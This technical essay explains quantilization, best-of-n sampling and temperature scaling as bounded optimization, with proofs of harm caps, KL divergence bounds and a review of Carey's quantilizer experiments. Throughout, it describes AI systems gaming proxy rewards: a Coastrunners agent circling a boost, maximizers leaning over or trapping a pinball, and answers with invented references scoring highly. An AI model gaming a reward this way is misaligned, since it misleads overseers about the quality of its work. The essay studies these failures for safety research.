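# Best-of-n sampling and temperature scaling as forms of bounded optimization

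## Two ways to change what a model outputs

Best-of-n sampling and temperature scaling change what a language model outputs without retraining it. Best-of-n draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest external score. Temperature scaling makes the more likely continuations even more likely and uses no external score. Both are forms of bounded optimization because each pushes the output toward something (a high score or a high probability) and has a setting that controls how hard it pushes. Quantilization, a less familiar method from theoretical work on AI safety, also pushes toward a high score, but has a proven limit on the harm it can cause when the score is wrong. Whether that guarantee extends to best-of-n or temperature scaling depends on how each method shifts probability between outputs.

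### From tokens to whole outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the vocabulary cut down to four words, where the next word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end.

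The probability of a whole output follows by multiplication. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, write it as a product of conditional probabilities, which for an output of k tokens is

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁).

The vertical bar means "given". If the model picks "all" with probability 0.44 and then gives "the" a probability of 0.77, the two-word continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The product shrinks quickly as the output gets longer. An output of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Almost any particular paragraph is therefore very improbable, so its probability is useful mainly for comparison with that of another output, or with that of the same output under a different sampling method.

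The base distribution, written p, is the distribution over complete outputs that a method starts from. The machine learning literature often calls it the reference policy. It depends on the prompt, which the notation here omits. In what follows, the base distribution is usually a model trained to imitate people. This training happens in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. People wrote most of that text, so predicting it well means reproducing how people write, argue and answer questions. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* argues that an accurate enough predictor of documents has to simulate the human-like characters who appear in them. Developers usually then train the model to follow instructions and to produce the answers that human raters prefer, and both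 stages shift the distribution.

A model that imitates people reproduces their errors along with their competence. If many people repeat the same mistake in the same words, a good imitator gives those words a high probability.

### Proxy scores and hidden costs

A program needs a measure of quality to pick the better of two outputs, but the qualities that matter usually take a lot of work to judge. OpenAI's post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law gives helpfulness and factual accuracy as examples, since a person has to check the answer carefully to judge either one. The company therefore trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict human preferences, and uses its predictions in place of the judgments. The prediction is a proxy score, a measurable quantity that ranks outputs. It can differ from the true value, which is what the people running the system want from an output.

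Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who expressed the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. Wells Fargo, an American bank, is an example of the law. It set its employees sales targets and tied their pay to them. Employees responded by secretly opening deposit and credit card accounts for existing customers and moving the customers' money into them, which often left the customers with fees to pay. In its own analysis, the bank found more than two million accounts that customers may not have authorized, according to *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* (2016), the notice in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, announced a $100 million fine.

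Here the number of accounts is the proxy score. An account opened in secret raises it as much as one a customer asked for. The fees and the misuse of customers' money are a hidden cost, meaning harm that the proxy score does not measure. Sales figures may be a reasonable guide to a branch's work while secret accounts are rare, but the targets gave employees a reason to open many of them.

Software finds similar gaps. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, recalls a program trained to play the boat-racing game *Coastrunners*, which earned its points by driving in a small circle to hit the same boost over and over and never completed the race. Carey also supplies the bookkeeping. He writes the true performance of an action as the sum of an explicit reward, which the designer specified, and an implicit reward, which the designer cared about but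 left out. With the sign of the second term reversed, this becomes

true value = proxy score − hidden cost.

Hidden cost is zero or positive here unless stated otherwise. The analysis therefore covers outputs that are worse than their scores suggest, but not outputs that are better.

Human behavior can carry some of the information that the score lacks. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the intuition that a teacher may leave some failures out of a written score, but these should not be failures the teacher often commits when demonstrating the task. A Wells Fargo manager who never thought to write "do not open accounts in secret" into the sales target could still have shown a new employee a normal day's work in which nobody opened one. This is why the method starts from a base distribution that imitates people and moves away from it by only a limited amount.

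### Measuring how far a method moves

To limit the movement, we have to measure it. The most direct measure is the probability ratio, which is an output's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the base distribution. Suppose a model has two possible outputs, A and B, each with probability 1/2, and a method changes these probabilities to 3/4 and 1/4. The ratio is then 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. A ratio of 1 means the method did not change the output's probability, and a ratio of 0 means the output can no longer occur. A method's ratio cap is the largest ratio it can give any output.

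The second measure, KL divergence (after the statisticians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler), condenses all the ratios into a single number. It is the average logarithm of the probability ratio, with the average taken under the new distribution. Writing π for the new distribution,

KL = Σ π(x) × ln[π(x) / p(x)],

where the sum runs over all outputs x and ln is the natural logarithm. The unit is the nat. For A and B the calculation is 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5, which is 0.304 − 0.173, or about 0.13 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use the same pair of equally likely outputs, with a score that prefers one of them. Drawing two outputs and keeping the better one gives exactly the 3/4 and 1/4 above, since the worse output survives only if both draws produce it. With n draws the worse output survives with probability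 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the KL divergence climbs toward ln 2, about 0.69 nats, and never passes it, because a distribution that started at one half can do no more than make the preferred output certain.

OpenAI uses KL divergence to measure how much optimization a method has applied. Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay small even when one rare output becomes far more common. If a method raises the probability of a harmful output from 0.001 to 0.1 and lowers that of a harmless one from 0.999 to 0.9, the harmful output becomes a hundred times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.37 nats. Making one of two equally likely outputs certain gives a KL divergence of about 0.69 nats, though no output becomes more than twice as likely. Anyone worried about rare disasters therefore has reason to look at the ratio cap as well as the KL divergence.

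### Three procedures

Sampling directly from the base distribution often gives poor results. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model's vocabulary contains many odd tokens, each improbable, whose combined probability is high enough to produce strange sentences. Always choosing the most likely token instead makes the text generic and repetitive. Practical methods fall between these two extremes or use an external score.

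Best-of-n takes a prompt, a base distribution, a proxy score and a whole number n. It draws n complete outputs independently, scores each one and returns the output with the highest score. With n = 1 this is ordinary sampling. A larger n raises the expected score and moves the result further from the base distribution, with a KL divergence that grows at most roughly as the logarithm of n. The procedure needs only samples and scores, so it works without access to the model's probabilities. In WebGPT, an OpenAI system that browsed the web to answer questions, picking the best of 64 answers beat a version trained by reinforcement learning, though it needed more computation for every question.

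Temperature scaling takes a prompt, the model's next-token probabilities and a positive number T, the temperature. In the usual token-level form, the program raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results to sum to 1 and draws a token, repeating this at every step. It produces one output and uses no score. In the textbook example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and lowers the probability of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02, while a temperature of 0.1 raises "all" to 0.95. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. A related method raises the probability of each whole output to a power α and rescales once, which gives the power distribution. Karan and Du prove that this differs from lowering the temperature token by token, a point that *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) repeats. Sharpening is any reweighting that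 moves probability toward outputs that are already likely under the model.

Quantilization takes a base distribution, a proxy score and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the possible outputs by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability, and draws one at random in proportion to the base probabilities. The top tenth might therefore contain a handful of common answers or millions of rare ones. This rule, called a q-quantilizer, imitates the base distribution at q = 1 and approaches a pure maximizer of the score as q shrinks toward zero. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the institute's summary of her work, describes quantilization as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, and reports her proof that the expected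 cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of the base distribution.

A proxy score guides best-of-n and quantilization, while the model's own probabilities guide temperature scaling. Either guide can be wrong. A score can reward answers that exploit a flaw in it, and a model's probabilities can favor a mistake because people make it often. Which method limits the damage when its guide is wrong?

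### A running example

To compare the methods, suppose someone asks a model why summers are warmer than winters, and the base distribution contains three kinds of answer. A million ordinary answers, all sound but worded differently, share a total probability of 0.989 equally. One stock answer, that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, has a probability of 0.01. It is wrong, but the proxy score doesn't reflect the error. The remaining 0.001 is shared equally by a thousand answers that exploit the proxy, perhaps with invented references that a reward model scores highly, and these score higher than all the others.

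| Kind of answer | Number of answers | Base probability of each | Total base probability | Hidden cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000,000 | 0.000000989 | 0.989 | 0 |
| Stock | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Exploit | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1 |

The stock answer is about ten thousand times as probable as any single ordinary answer. Each exploit is almost exactly as probable as each ordinary answer, and exploits are rare as a group only because there are a thousand of them and a million ordinary answers. The expected hidden cost of an answer drawn from the base distribution is 0.01 × 1 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.011. On average, eleven out of a thousand such draws would do harm, ten by repeating the stock answer and one by exploiting the score.

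## What quantilization guarantees

A q-quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Its expected hidden harm, meaning harm the proxy score leaves out, is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's, whichever outputs cause it. Taylor proved this in her 2016 paper on quantilizers, and also proved that no other rule with the same cap gets a higher expected proxy score. The bound on harm requires hidden harm to be zero or positive, so it weakens or fails when the score also leaves out benefits.

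### The exact rule

The top fraction q of the base distribution rarely ends exactly between two outputs, so the exact rule needs a cutoff. This is the output that brings the total base probability to q, counting down from the highest score and taking ties in any order. The new distribution, written Q, gives

- p(x)/q to each output x above the cutoff,
- the probability that is left over to the cutoff output,
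- zero to each output below the cutoff.

Suppose there are four outputs with base probabilities 0.05, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.88, listed from the highest score to the lowest, and q is 0.1. Quantilization multiplies the first two probabilities by ten, giving 0.5 and 0.3. The third output is the cutoff, because the running total of base probabilities passes 0.1 there. Multiplying its probability by ten would give 0.4, but only 0.2 is left, so it gets 0.2 and the fourth gets 0.

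The leftover share never breaks the cap. If the outputs above the cutoff have a total base probability of A, the cutoff output t gets (q − A)/q. Adding t brought the total to at least q, so p(t) is at least q − A, and the share is at most p(t)/q. Every output therefore satisfies

Q(x) ≤ p(x)/q.

A language model has too many possible outputs to list, but a program can approximate the rule by sampling. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, a forum post that introduces the idea, describes a program that draws many outputs from a trusted model, scores them to estimate the cutoff, and then keeps drawing until an output scores above it. That last step takes about 1/q draws per returned output. The same commenter calls best-of-n a simpler method that is almost as good.

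Another commenter worried that a very capable system could crowd the top tenth with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan. This wouldn't work under the exact rule, because the top tenth is defined as a tenth of the base distribution's probability, regardless of the number of outputs. In the running example, the thousand exploits share a probability of 0.001. A million exploits sharing the same 0.001 would take up no more of the top tenth.

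### The bound on hidden cost

Write c(x) for the hidden cost of output x. Multiplying both sides of the inequality above by c(x) and adding up over all outputs gives

Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ Σ [p(x)/q]c(x) = (1/q) × Σ p(x)c(x).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the last sum is the base distribution's. The proof assumes only that c(x) is never negative, since multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. It uses no information about which outputs are harmful or how the harm relates to the score.

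In the running example, the base distribution has an expected hidden cost of 0.011, so a 0.1-quantilizer's is at most 0.11. The exploits have the highest scores, so they are all in the top tenth, and their total probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01. The stock answer has a larger effect on the expected hidden cost. If it ranks above the cutoff, its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.1 and the expected hidden cost is exactly 0.11. If it ranks below the cutoff, the quantilizer never picks it, and the expected hidden cost falls slightly to 0.01.

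For a 0.01-quantilizer the multiple is 100 and the limit is 1.1, which is uninformative because no answer has a hidden cost above 1. The exploits have a total probability of 0.1. If the stock answer ranks just below them, it gets the remaining 0.9, and every answer the quantilizer gives is harmful. To keep the expected hidden cost of a 0.01-quantilizer to 0.05, we would need a base distribution with an expected hidden cost of at most 0.0005, or one harmful answer in 2,000 draws.

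The bound also applies to the probability of any kind of behavior, because if that behavior has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected cost equals the probability of the behavior. This helps answer an old objection to agents that settle for a good enough score, which is that they might build a maximizer as an easy way to reach it. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if handing decisions to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution. If one in a million plans drawn from the base distribution involves building a maximizer, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses such a plan with probability at most one in a hundred thousand, however well the plan scores.

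### Why a cap is necessary

Suppose we know only that the base distribution's expected hidden cost is at most k. An adversary may place the cost on any outputs, as long as the average stays within k. The most damaging choice is to put all of it on the output whose probability the rule has multiplied most. If that output has base probability p* and probability ratio r, the adversary can give it a cost of k/p*. Its new probability is r × p*, so the expected hidden cost becomes

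r × p* × k/p* = rk.

The worst-case expected hidden cost is therefore k times the largest ratio, so it has no limit if the rule doesn't cap its ratios.

A pure maximizer always returns the same output, which raises that output's probability to 1. For a 200-token text with a base probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, this is an increase by a factor of about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Any rule that always returns one particular output has the same problem, including always taking the option at the 95th percentile, which a reader of *explained simply quantilizers* asked about as an alternative to choosing at random. That option's score may look moderate, but we have no assurance that the output is harmless. Random choice spreads the probability over many outputs, and the base distribution's low average cost limits how many of them can be very harmful.

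Outputs that the base distribution never produces are worse still. They contribute nothing to its average cost, so the adversary can make them arbitrarily harmful without exceeding k. Carey points out that this problem affects many methods that combine imitation with optimization by maximizing a weighted sum of the two. When actions are continuous, each exact action has probability zero, so a method that settles on one has no guarantee.

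### The highest score under a given cap

Taylor's second theorem is that quantilization gives the highest expected proxy score of any method that obeys a ratio cap of 1/q. The cap limits the probability of each output x to p(x)/q. A quantilizer gives the highest-scoring output as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. Any other method leaves some output below its cap while giving probability to one with a lower or equal score, so moving that probability to the first output can't reduce the expected score.

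With the adversary's best move taken into account, the true value that a quantilizer guarantees is

expected proxy score − k/q.

Lowering q raises both the first term and the k/q subtracted from it. Suppose that under the base distribution the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and k is 0.011, measured in the same units. The top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2. Plain imitation (q = 1) guarantees 0.5 − 0.011, or 0.489. A 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 0.95 − 0.11, or 0.84, while a 0.01-quantilizer guarantees 0.995 − 1.1, which is below zero. The best choice is q = √(2k), about 0.15, which guarantees 0.85. If k were 0.5 or more, imitation would be best. As long as k is above zero and the scores have an upper limit, pure maximization is never best, because k/q grows without limit as q shrinks.

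In practice nobody knows k exactly, and a bad choice of q can spoil the result. If q is too large, the quantilizer mostly returns mediocre outputs. If q is too small, everything above the cutoff may have a high hidden cost, as in the running example at q = 0.001, where only exploits remain. In some tasks, the only way to get a high score is to do harm, so no value of q is useful and quantilization can't make up for the bad proxy. The theorem's bound still holds in these tasks. If every output in the top hundredth has a hidden cost of 1, the base distribution must have an expected hidden cost of at least 0.01, and the bound at q = 0.01 is a hundred times that, or at least 1.

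One proposed fix is to sample from all outputs whose scores are within some percentage of the highest score. This excludes the mediocre ones but gives up the fixed cap, because the outputs near the maximum might have a total base probability of one in a billion. Another is to discard the top of the ranking and sample, for instance, between the 85th and 95th percentiles. That band also contains a tenth of the base probability, so the cap is still ten and the worst case is no better, while the expected score is lower. In the running example, discarding the top thousandth would remove every exploit, but we know that only because their positions are given. Discarding the top makes sense with that kind of knowledge, for instance that the score's errors grow quickly toward the upper end.

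Many methods limit the KL divergence from the base distribution instead of the largest probability ratio. *renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, relates these methods to quantilization through Rényi divergence, a family of measures of the distance between two distributions. Rényi divergence of order 1 is KL divergence, and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. If an agent maximizes its expected score minus a penalty of γ > 0 times the divergence, the best distribution at infinite order is a quantilizer. At order 1 it is the base distribution with each probability multiplied by e^(score/γ) and the results rescaled to sum to 1. If scores run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.1, this multiplies the odds of a top-scoring output against a bottom-scoring one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

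The post also gives a case in which the stricter limit is a handicap. Suppose an AI can solve Sudoku puzzles but can't learn to solve them the way a person does. Its imitation of a person will rarely produce a correct solution. A quantilizer built on that imitation will usually fail too, unless q is very small, because a q of 0.1, for example, makes a correct solution at most ten times as likely. An agent with a penalty of finite order may solve the puzzle, but there is little assurance that it will do so in a human way.

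### Is a quantilizer only a weak maximizer?

One objection to quantilization is that it amounts to ordinary maximization with a short output. In a long, fixed list of random samples from the base distribution, about one in every 1/q falls in the top fraction q, so we expect to find one within roughly the first 1/q entries. Writing down its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. A maximizer that can output only a list position of that many bits will do about as well as the quantilizer.

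The converse also holds if the base distribution chooses a strategy by tossing a coin for each bit. Any strategy that takes n bits to specify then has a probability of about 1/2ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q near 1/2ⁿ will do about as well as the best n-bit strategy. Researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting what it can output, and had generally found this unsatisfactory. The objection is that if quantilization amounts to the same restriction, it is no better.

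The objection's arithmetic is correct. When the cutoff falls exactly between two outputs, the KL divergence of a q-quantilizer from its base distribution is ln(1/q) nats, or log₂(1/q) bits. But the danger in a few bits depends on what they select from. Suppose people use a joystick to make a humanoid robot prepare coffee, and succeed about half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer over a good imitation of them draws from the best quarter of human attempts. It resembles a maximizer that can send only two bits, which determine which of four simulated people takes the joystick. If the base distribution were random motor commands instead, nearly all samples would leave the robot twitching on the floor. A quantilizer would then need an extremely small q to get any coffee, and there is no reason to think that the rare successful sequences would be safe. The objection therefore holds for quantilizers over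 random strategies, but it doesn't address the reason for starting from human behavior.

### When the score also leaves out benefits

So far hidden cost has been zero or positive. Carey also allows negative hidden cost, meaning a benefit that the score doesn't measure. He again assumes that the base distribution's average hidden cost is at most k, and asks which rule has the highest guaranteed true value.

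| Range of hidden cost | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or higher, no upper limit | Quantilization | Its expected score − k/q |
| −b or higher, no upper limit | Quantilization | Its expected score − (k + b)/q + b |
| m or lower, no lower limit | Maximization or imitation, whichever guarantees more | Highest score − m, or base expected score − k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitation | Base expected score − k |

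When an output can have a hidden benefit of up to b, we can add b to every hidden cost so that none is negative, apply the original bound, and then subtract b. The resulting bound can be much weaker. With k = 0.011 and q = 0.1, the limit on expected hidden cost rises from 0.11 to 0.2 if b is 0.01, and to 4.61 if b is 0.5. The average hidden cost under the base distribution may now be low because equally large benefits cancel out serious harm, and the quantilizer can multiply that harm while discarding the benefits.

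Quantilization loses its advantage if harm is bounded but benefit isn't. With evenly spread scores again, k = 0.011 and a maximum hidden cost of 0.2, maximization guarantees 1 − 0.2, or 0.8, because no output can cost more than 0.2. A 0.1-quantilizer guarantees only 0.95 − 0.2, or 0.75. The adversary can give every output in the top tenth the maximum cost and still keep the base distribution's average cost low by giving a huge benefit to an output below the cutoff, which the quantilizer never picks. Imitation guarantees 0.489, but it would have the best guarantee if a single output could cost 1, since maximization would then guarantee 0. In his proof, Carey splits any rule into a mixture of imitation and something else. The rule's guarantee is at most a weighted average of what imitation and maximization guarantee, so it can't exceed the better of the two.

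If hidden harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, even the smallest departure from the base distribution is unsafe in the worst case. In the earlier example, outputs A and B each have probability 1/2, and a rule changes these to 3/4 and 1/4. Suppose A has a hidden harm of M and B a hidden benefit of M. The average net harm is zero under the base distribution but 3M/4 − M/4, or M/2, under the new one, and M has no upper limit.

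The cap argument works again if we assume instead that the average *absolute* error of the score under the base distribution is at most k, so that a harm and a benefit add up instead of cancelling. The original proof needed only a quantity that is never negative, and absolute error is one, so the quantilizer's average absolute error is at most k/q. Its expected hidden cost can't be higher than that. In the case of A and B, the average absolute error is M, so under this assumption M can be at most k.

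This requires more of the base distribution, though. People's ordinary actions might have large effects, good and bad, that roughly cancel over many occasions. The average hidden cost would then be near zero, but the average absolute error would be large. MIRI lists this among the weaknesses Taylor identified, along with repeated decisions, and notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. The assumption that hidden cost is zero or positive is easier to accept for a narrow task with modest stakes, where the main worry is that the system will find a harmful shortcut.

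### Experiments with quantilizers

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an early test in a gridworld, a simple simulation in which a program moves between tiles and collects a reward on each one. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, ordinary tiles worth 0.1, and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. Q-learning, a standard method of learning from reward by trial and error, spent almost all of its time on the corrupt tile. After a million steps, a quantilizing agent had collected a similar observed reward to Q-learning and a much higher true reward, though its true reward also varied much more. The best setting for the quantilizer depended on the number of goal tiles, and a designer might not know the equivalent in a real task.

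Carey ran harder tests with human demonstrations on three simulated tasks, giving the learning programs a proxy score that differed from the true score.

| Task | True score | Proxy score | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Loses a point at every time step | How far right the car is | 901 |
| Hopper | Time survived plus distance moved forward | Average forward lean | 3,835 |
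| Video Pinball | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Game score | 380 |

In Mountain Car, which Carey played himself, a car has to get out of a valley between two hills. He and a student volunteer recorded the demonstrations for Hopper, a simulated robot that has to hop forward, in about four hours. He reports 3,835 demonstrations in total, but the separate counts he gives, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 3,735. The pinball games came from an existing collection of human play. That task penalizes a known trick of keeping the ball bouncing between two bumpers indefinitely.

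Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score, kept the top fraction, and trained a neural network to imitate them. For comparison, he trained another network to imitate all the demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning program to maximize the proxy. The maximizers exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball program trapped the ball. Each maximizer got a high proxy score and a low true score, and the quantilizers did better every time.

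The results were much less favorable when the quantilizers were compared with plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger fractions gained little. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. This is nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts. Hidden cost is sure to be zero or positive only in Video Pinball, where the trick can only lower the true score. In Hopper and Mountain Car, hidden cost has no limit in either direction, so quantilization has no guarantee.

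The poor pinball result doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows a quantilizer's hidden cost to rise as high as 1/q times the base level. It may also reflect how Carey built the quantilizers. As he notes, they learned from a sample of demonstrations without access to the underlying distribution, and the networks only approximated the distribution they were meant to copy. A tenth of 380 games is 38, which is very few to learn pinball from. Smaller fractions produced higher proxy scores in Mountain Car and Hopper, but Carey found no clear trend in Video Pinball, so those networks may not have been working as quantilizers. He trained five networks per setting, and his paper is inconsistent about the settings, giving a range of 0.125 to 0.5 in the text but including 0.1 and 0.01 in the plotted results. The experiments are good evidence that limited optimization can avoid the worst exploits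 of a bad score, but weak evidence that it beats imitation. A network that only approximates a quantilizer may also give some behaviors far more than 1/q times their base probability, and the proof doesn't apply to a network that does.

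## Best-of-n: a cap of n on every output

Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Its expected hidden cost is therefore at most n times the base distribution's, which is the same guarantee a q-quantilizer gives with q = 1/n. The proof takes one line and works for any proxy score. However, a quantilizer can return outputs that rank just as high on average with a cap about half as large.

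### How likely each output is to win

Suppose that no two outputs have the same score. Let F(x) be the total base probability of output x and everything that scores below it. The winner of n draws is x or something lower only if all n draws are, and this happens with probability F(x)ⁿ. By the same reasoning, the winner is something lower than x with probability [F(x) − p(x)]ⁿ. The difference is the probability that x itself wins:

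B(x) = F(x)ⁿ − [F(x) − p(x)]ⁿ.

Beirami and colleagues derive this formula for any model with a finite number of possible outputs. The scores affect the distribution only through how they rank the outputs, so doubling every score, or making the top output's score a thousand times higher, leaves the distribution unchanged.

The four outputs from the quantilizer example, listed from the highest score to the lowest, show how the two methods differ.

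| Base probability | Under a 0.1-quantilizer | Under best-of-10 | Ratio, 0.1-quantilizer | Ratio, best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.401 | 10 | 8.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.164 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.156 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 0.88 | 0 | 0.279 | 0 | 0.3 |

Best-of-10 has no cutoff. About 28% of the time all ten draws are the lowest-scoring output, and the method has nothing better to return.

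When every output is very improbable, as with most long texts, the probability ratio of x simplifies to almost exactly n × F(x)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(x) is the output's rank, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) use this form in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. With n = 16, the ratio is 16 at the top, 1 at a rank of 0.83 and about 0.0005 at the median. Best-of-16 therefore makes the top 17% of the base distribution more likely and everything else less likely.

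### The proof of the cap

Call the n candidates Y₁, …, Yₙ and the returned output Y. Since Y is one of the candidates and no hidden cost is negative,

c(Y) ≤ c(Y₁) + … + c(Yₙ).

Each candidate comes from the base distribution, so the right side averages n times the base distribution's expected hidden cost, and the left side can't average more than that.

The proof doesn't use the score, so the bound holds even if the score is noisy or an adversary reads all n candidates and picks the worst. The draws don't have to be independent, as long as each follows the base distribution. If we give a single output x a cost of 1 and all others a cost of 0, the same proof shows that B(x) ≤ n × p(x), so the ratio cap is n.

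For common outputs, the actual limit is slightly below n. An output can win only if it appears among the candidates, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p(x))ⁿ. An output with a base probability of 0.01 can therefore become at most 14.9 times as likely under best-of-16. For an output with a base probability of one in a million, the limit is 16 to three decimal places.

Several people have treated best-of-n sampling and quantilization as nearly interchangeable. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post on building quantilizers out of language models, proposes sampling several times and returning the top output as the simplest way to build one. The cap justifies this for worst-case harm, although the table above shows that the resulting distribution is different. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* mentions another option, which is to draw n outputs and choose at random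 among the best of them. If the program chooses among the best k, the cap is n/k, because a random one of the k does on average 1/k of their total harm, and their total is at most that of all n. With k = 1 this is best-of-n. If n and k both grow while k/n stays at 0.1, the rule approaches a 0.1-quantilizer but needs many more draws.

The proof limits best-of-n's average hidden cost to n times the base distribution's average, provided the base average is finite. The guarantee therefore holds even if a single output's hidden cost has no upper limit, contrary to a comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. The comment does point to a practical difficulty, since a few enormous costs make the average hard to estimate. An output with a base probability of one in a million and a cost of a billion adds 1,000 to the average, yet someone who inspected 10,000 samples would probably never see it.

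The post's author is doubtful about the whole approach for a different reason. Drawing more samples makes the method more powerful only by reaching outputs that are less likely under the trusted distribution, so danger rises with capability, and the gain in bits is small for the computation used. One reply is that quantilizers are meant to be safer than a system that doesn't start from imitation, not safer than the imitative model itself. The cap supports this reply because it guarantees that best-of-16 is at most sixteen times as harmful as the model it samples from, but not that the model is safe.

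### The KL divergence

Best-of-n does something like taking the top 1/n of the base distribution, so one might guess that its KL divergence is ln n, the value for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The true figure is lower. When single outputs are very improbable, the logarithm of the ratio is ln n + (n − 1) × ln F(x). The winner's rank is the highest of n numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of that highest number averages −1/n. The KL divergence is therefore

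ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats. The correction is always less than 1 nat, so the KL divergence grows like the logarithm of n, while the cap grows in proportion to n. Going from 16 to 64 draws quadruples the cap but raises the KL divergence only to 3.17 nats. OpenAI calculates that reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 draws, and for this reason considers best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

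Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which OpenAI and many others gave as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. In their example with two equally likely outputs, the formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases, while the actual value never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The KL divergence levels off for any finite set of outputs once n is large enough for the best one to turn up in nearly every batch. For 1,000 equally likely outputs, it levels off at around n = 1,000.

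The formula is nearly exact when the candidates are unlikely to include the same output twice. If no output has a base probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is 480δ for n = 16. If δ is one in a million, the gap is below 0.0005 nats. In the running example, one common answer has probability 0.01, so the bound is 4.8 nats, which is too loose to be useful. A finer bound replaces δ with the sum of the squared base probabilities. That sum is about 0.0001 in the example, so the gap is at most 0.05 nats.

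For prompts with short factual answers, however, such as "What is the capital of France?", tests on Google's language model Gemma 9B found that the formula was already well above the true value at n of about 20. Researchers who relied on the formula have therefore overstated how far best-of-n moves from the base model, which made best-of-n look worse than it is in their comparisons with other methods.

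Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a second proof of the upper bound that allows tied scores and infinitely many outputs. He starts from n random numbers with a continuous distribution, for which the formula is exact, and converts them into scores and then into outputs. Converting two distributions in the same way can't increase the KL divergence between them, so the value for the outputs is at most the value for the numbers. The method also gives bounds for other measures, including Rényi divergence of order a:

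[1/(a − 1)] × ln[nᵃ / (a(n − 1) + 1)].

As a approaches 1, this becomes the KL formula. As a grows without limit, it approaches ln n, the logarithm of the cap. For n = 16, these limits are 1.84 and 2.77 nats. They are close because best-of-n spreads the shift in probability over many outputs and gives none of them an extreme ratio.

### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

The safety guarantee for best-of-n comes from the cap of n on every output, not from its small KL divergence. Other methods with the same KL divergence can be far more dangerous.

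Consider a kind of output so rare that the base distribution produces it once in a billion draws. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an approximation for the KL divergence of a policy that copies the base distribution except that it produces such an output with probability α:

KL ≈ α × ln(α / base probability).

With α = 0.1, the KL divergence is about 0.1 × ln(100,000,000), or 1.84 nats, the same as for best-of-16. (The exact value is 1.75.) Some policy with the KL divergence of best-of-16 could therefore raise the probability of a disaster from one in a billion to one in ten. Best-of-16 can raise it to at most 16 in a billion, even if the proxy score ranks the disaster above everything else. At 10 nats, another policy could make the disaster happen about half the time, while best-of-60,000 could raise its probability to at most 6 in 100,000.

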